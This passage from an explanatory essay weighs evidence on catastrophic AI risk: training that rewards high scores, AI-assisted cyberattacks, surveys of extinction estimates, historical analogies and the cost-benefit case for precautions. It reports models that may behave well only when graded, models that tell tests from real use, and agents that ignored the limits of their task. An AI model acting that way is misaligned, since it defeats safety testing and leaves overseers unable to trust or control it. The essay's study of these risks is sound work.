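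This is good evidence that training can produce the tendency, at least in some models. But OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, and the trend varied between tests. A preference for high scores is different from a plan to take power. The practical danger is that such a model could pass a safety test because it predicts that a grader will reward good behavior, then behave differently when nobody is grading it.

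The July agents' interest in their scorer looks similar, but nobody has shown that the same kind of training caused it.

### Harm that people cause with AI

The claim that AI will help people cause mass harm does not depend on AI having goals of its own. According to Bengio's report, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the flaws in real software, and criminals and government-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, so the report left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

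Evidence about biological weapons is less direct. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That is weaker evidence than seeing a model provide such help, and a novice would still need materials and practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences against attacks than try to restrict access to capable AI, an approach they expect to fail.

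National security specialists take both kinds of danger seriously. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050.

### How likely is extinction?

Individual researchers give very different figures. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said he saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a figure of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if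 nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Journalists are more likely to repeat such figures than an estimate of 0.1%, which makes alarm look more common than it is.

Surveys reduce this problem but do not remove it. The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace's team asked, without setting a deadline, about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending an event at Harvard.

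| Group | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 study | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried specialists, 2023 study | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
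| Audience at the Harvard event | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no date | Median about 50% |

The researchers' mean is three times their median because some gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to Grace and colleagues. Grace ran another round in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when AI Impacts' *FAQ* appeared in October 2025.

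Researchers look much less worried when asked other questions. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, and 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The headline overstates the result, because someone can worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a 5% chance. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

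People are also bad at putting numbers on rare events. In one 2023 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the chance in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million.

Moderate disagreements about each step can also produce large gaps between overall estimates. Suppose a catastrophe requires all three of the conditions in Bengio's report. Someone who gives each condition a 60% chance, once the previous ones hold, gets an overall chance of 22%. Someone who gives each 30% gets 2.7%, and someone who gives each 10% gets 0.1%. These estimates cover almost the whole range in the 2023 study, even though none of the three people is close to certain about any step.

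### Looking for a question that would settle it

The tournament forecasters' near-term accuracy gives no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%. In the 2023 study, the sceptics and the worried specialists tried another way to settle the dispute. They spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. An example in the study shows why the effect is so small. A sceptic who starts at 1% might go up to 3.4% after a worrying answer, which is still far below 20%, and down to 0.4% after a reassuring one.

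Much of the disagreement was about speed. The worried specialists' median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals after people arrived.

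The sceptics also said that real demonstrations of harmful behavior would persuade them more than theory. The Hugging Face attack was such a demonstration, although it did not show AI copying itself to survive. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether it persuaded them. Another set of tournament questions closes in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

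### Szilard or recombinant DNA?

People who warn about AI often compare themselves with Szilard. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* concludes from his story that someone can sometimes foresee a drastic technology before everyone else, and that a famous expert's first intuition is a poor guide to whether one is coming.

The comparison works best for capability. Szilard recognized a general possibility, and other physicists were wrong to assume that it would stay out of reach. The comparison works less well for loss of control. In 1939 physicists could judge whether to take a chain reaction seriously by counting the neutrons from fission, but nobody has found a single measurement that would do this for control of AI. Szilard also worried that people would use a bomb on purpose, which is closer to the claim about misuse. His warning also had a harmful effect, because the letter he helped write,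 which Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939, helped start the American bomb project, while Germany never came close to a bomb.

The comparison with recombinant DNA also fails in important ways, though doubters can point out that the scientists who knew that technique best raised what still looks like a false alarm. Biologists relaxed their rules after testing the danger, and their tests stayed valid because the K-12 bacterium was much the same the following year. A test of one AI model may be out of date when the next one appears. Bengio's report also found that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which bacteria cannot do. The biologists of 1974 had seen no accident of the kind they feared, but by August 2026 AI researchers had seen a large group of agents ignore the limits of their task. The Asilomar meeting also did not cover deliberate weapons,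 the part of the danger that proved real.

Neither case gives a probability for AI, but they suggest looking for a measurement that would change both sides' minds, and for tests whose results will still apply to later models.

### When a small probability justifies action

One sceptic in the 2023 study said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Rabi had replied to Fermi in a similar way about a 10% risk of death.

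This is only partly right, as a calculation of expected loss shows. If a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and a precaution removes a fraction *r* of the risk, then

expected benefit = p × r × L

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and the precaution removes a tenth of the risk.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected benefit of the precaution |
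|---|---|
| 0.12% | $12 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion |
| 3% | $300 billion |
| 20% | $2 trillion |

A $10 billion programme of testing and security would be worth its cost at every probability in the table, including the sceptics'. A slowdown costing $500 billion would be worth it only at a probability of 20%. People who disagree about the probability can therefore still agree on cheap precautions, but not on expensive ones. The death of everyone would be far worse than losing a year's output, so a higher value for *L* would justify much more expensive precautions.

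The objection to that last step is that anyone can justify any precaution by imagining a bigger disaster. If the supposed loss grows a thousandfold each time its probability becomes a thousand times smaller, the expected loss never shrinks, and a society that reasoned this way would spend everything it had on imagined threats. Narayanan and Kapoor add that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no established theory to calculate from.

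The best reply concerns *r*. When a danger is merely imagined, nobody knows whether a precaution would reduce the risk or increase it, so there is no reason to expect a benefit, however large *L* is. Soddy's detonator for the whole Earth was a danger of this kind, unlike the ignition of the atmosphere, which physicists could check by calculation. The Szilard essay itself rejects the idea that every remote possibility is worth worrying about.

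Loss of control of AI falls between these cases. Researchers can describe how it might happen and have observed some of the steps, but nobody can calculate an upper limit on the risk. This is enough to justify precautions that are cheap, reversible or likely to produce better evidence, such as isolating agents during tests and letting outsiders investigate incidents. Expensive precautions need a stronger argument that they would work.

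The dispute over a pause is largely about whether it would work. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warns that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". The US Treasury says America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If that is true, America might give up a great deal by pausing and remove little of the risk. The 1,386 employees asked instead for an international effort to develop the means to slow AI research everywhere at once. Governments could fund that work now and decide later whether to slow research.
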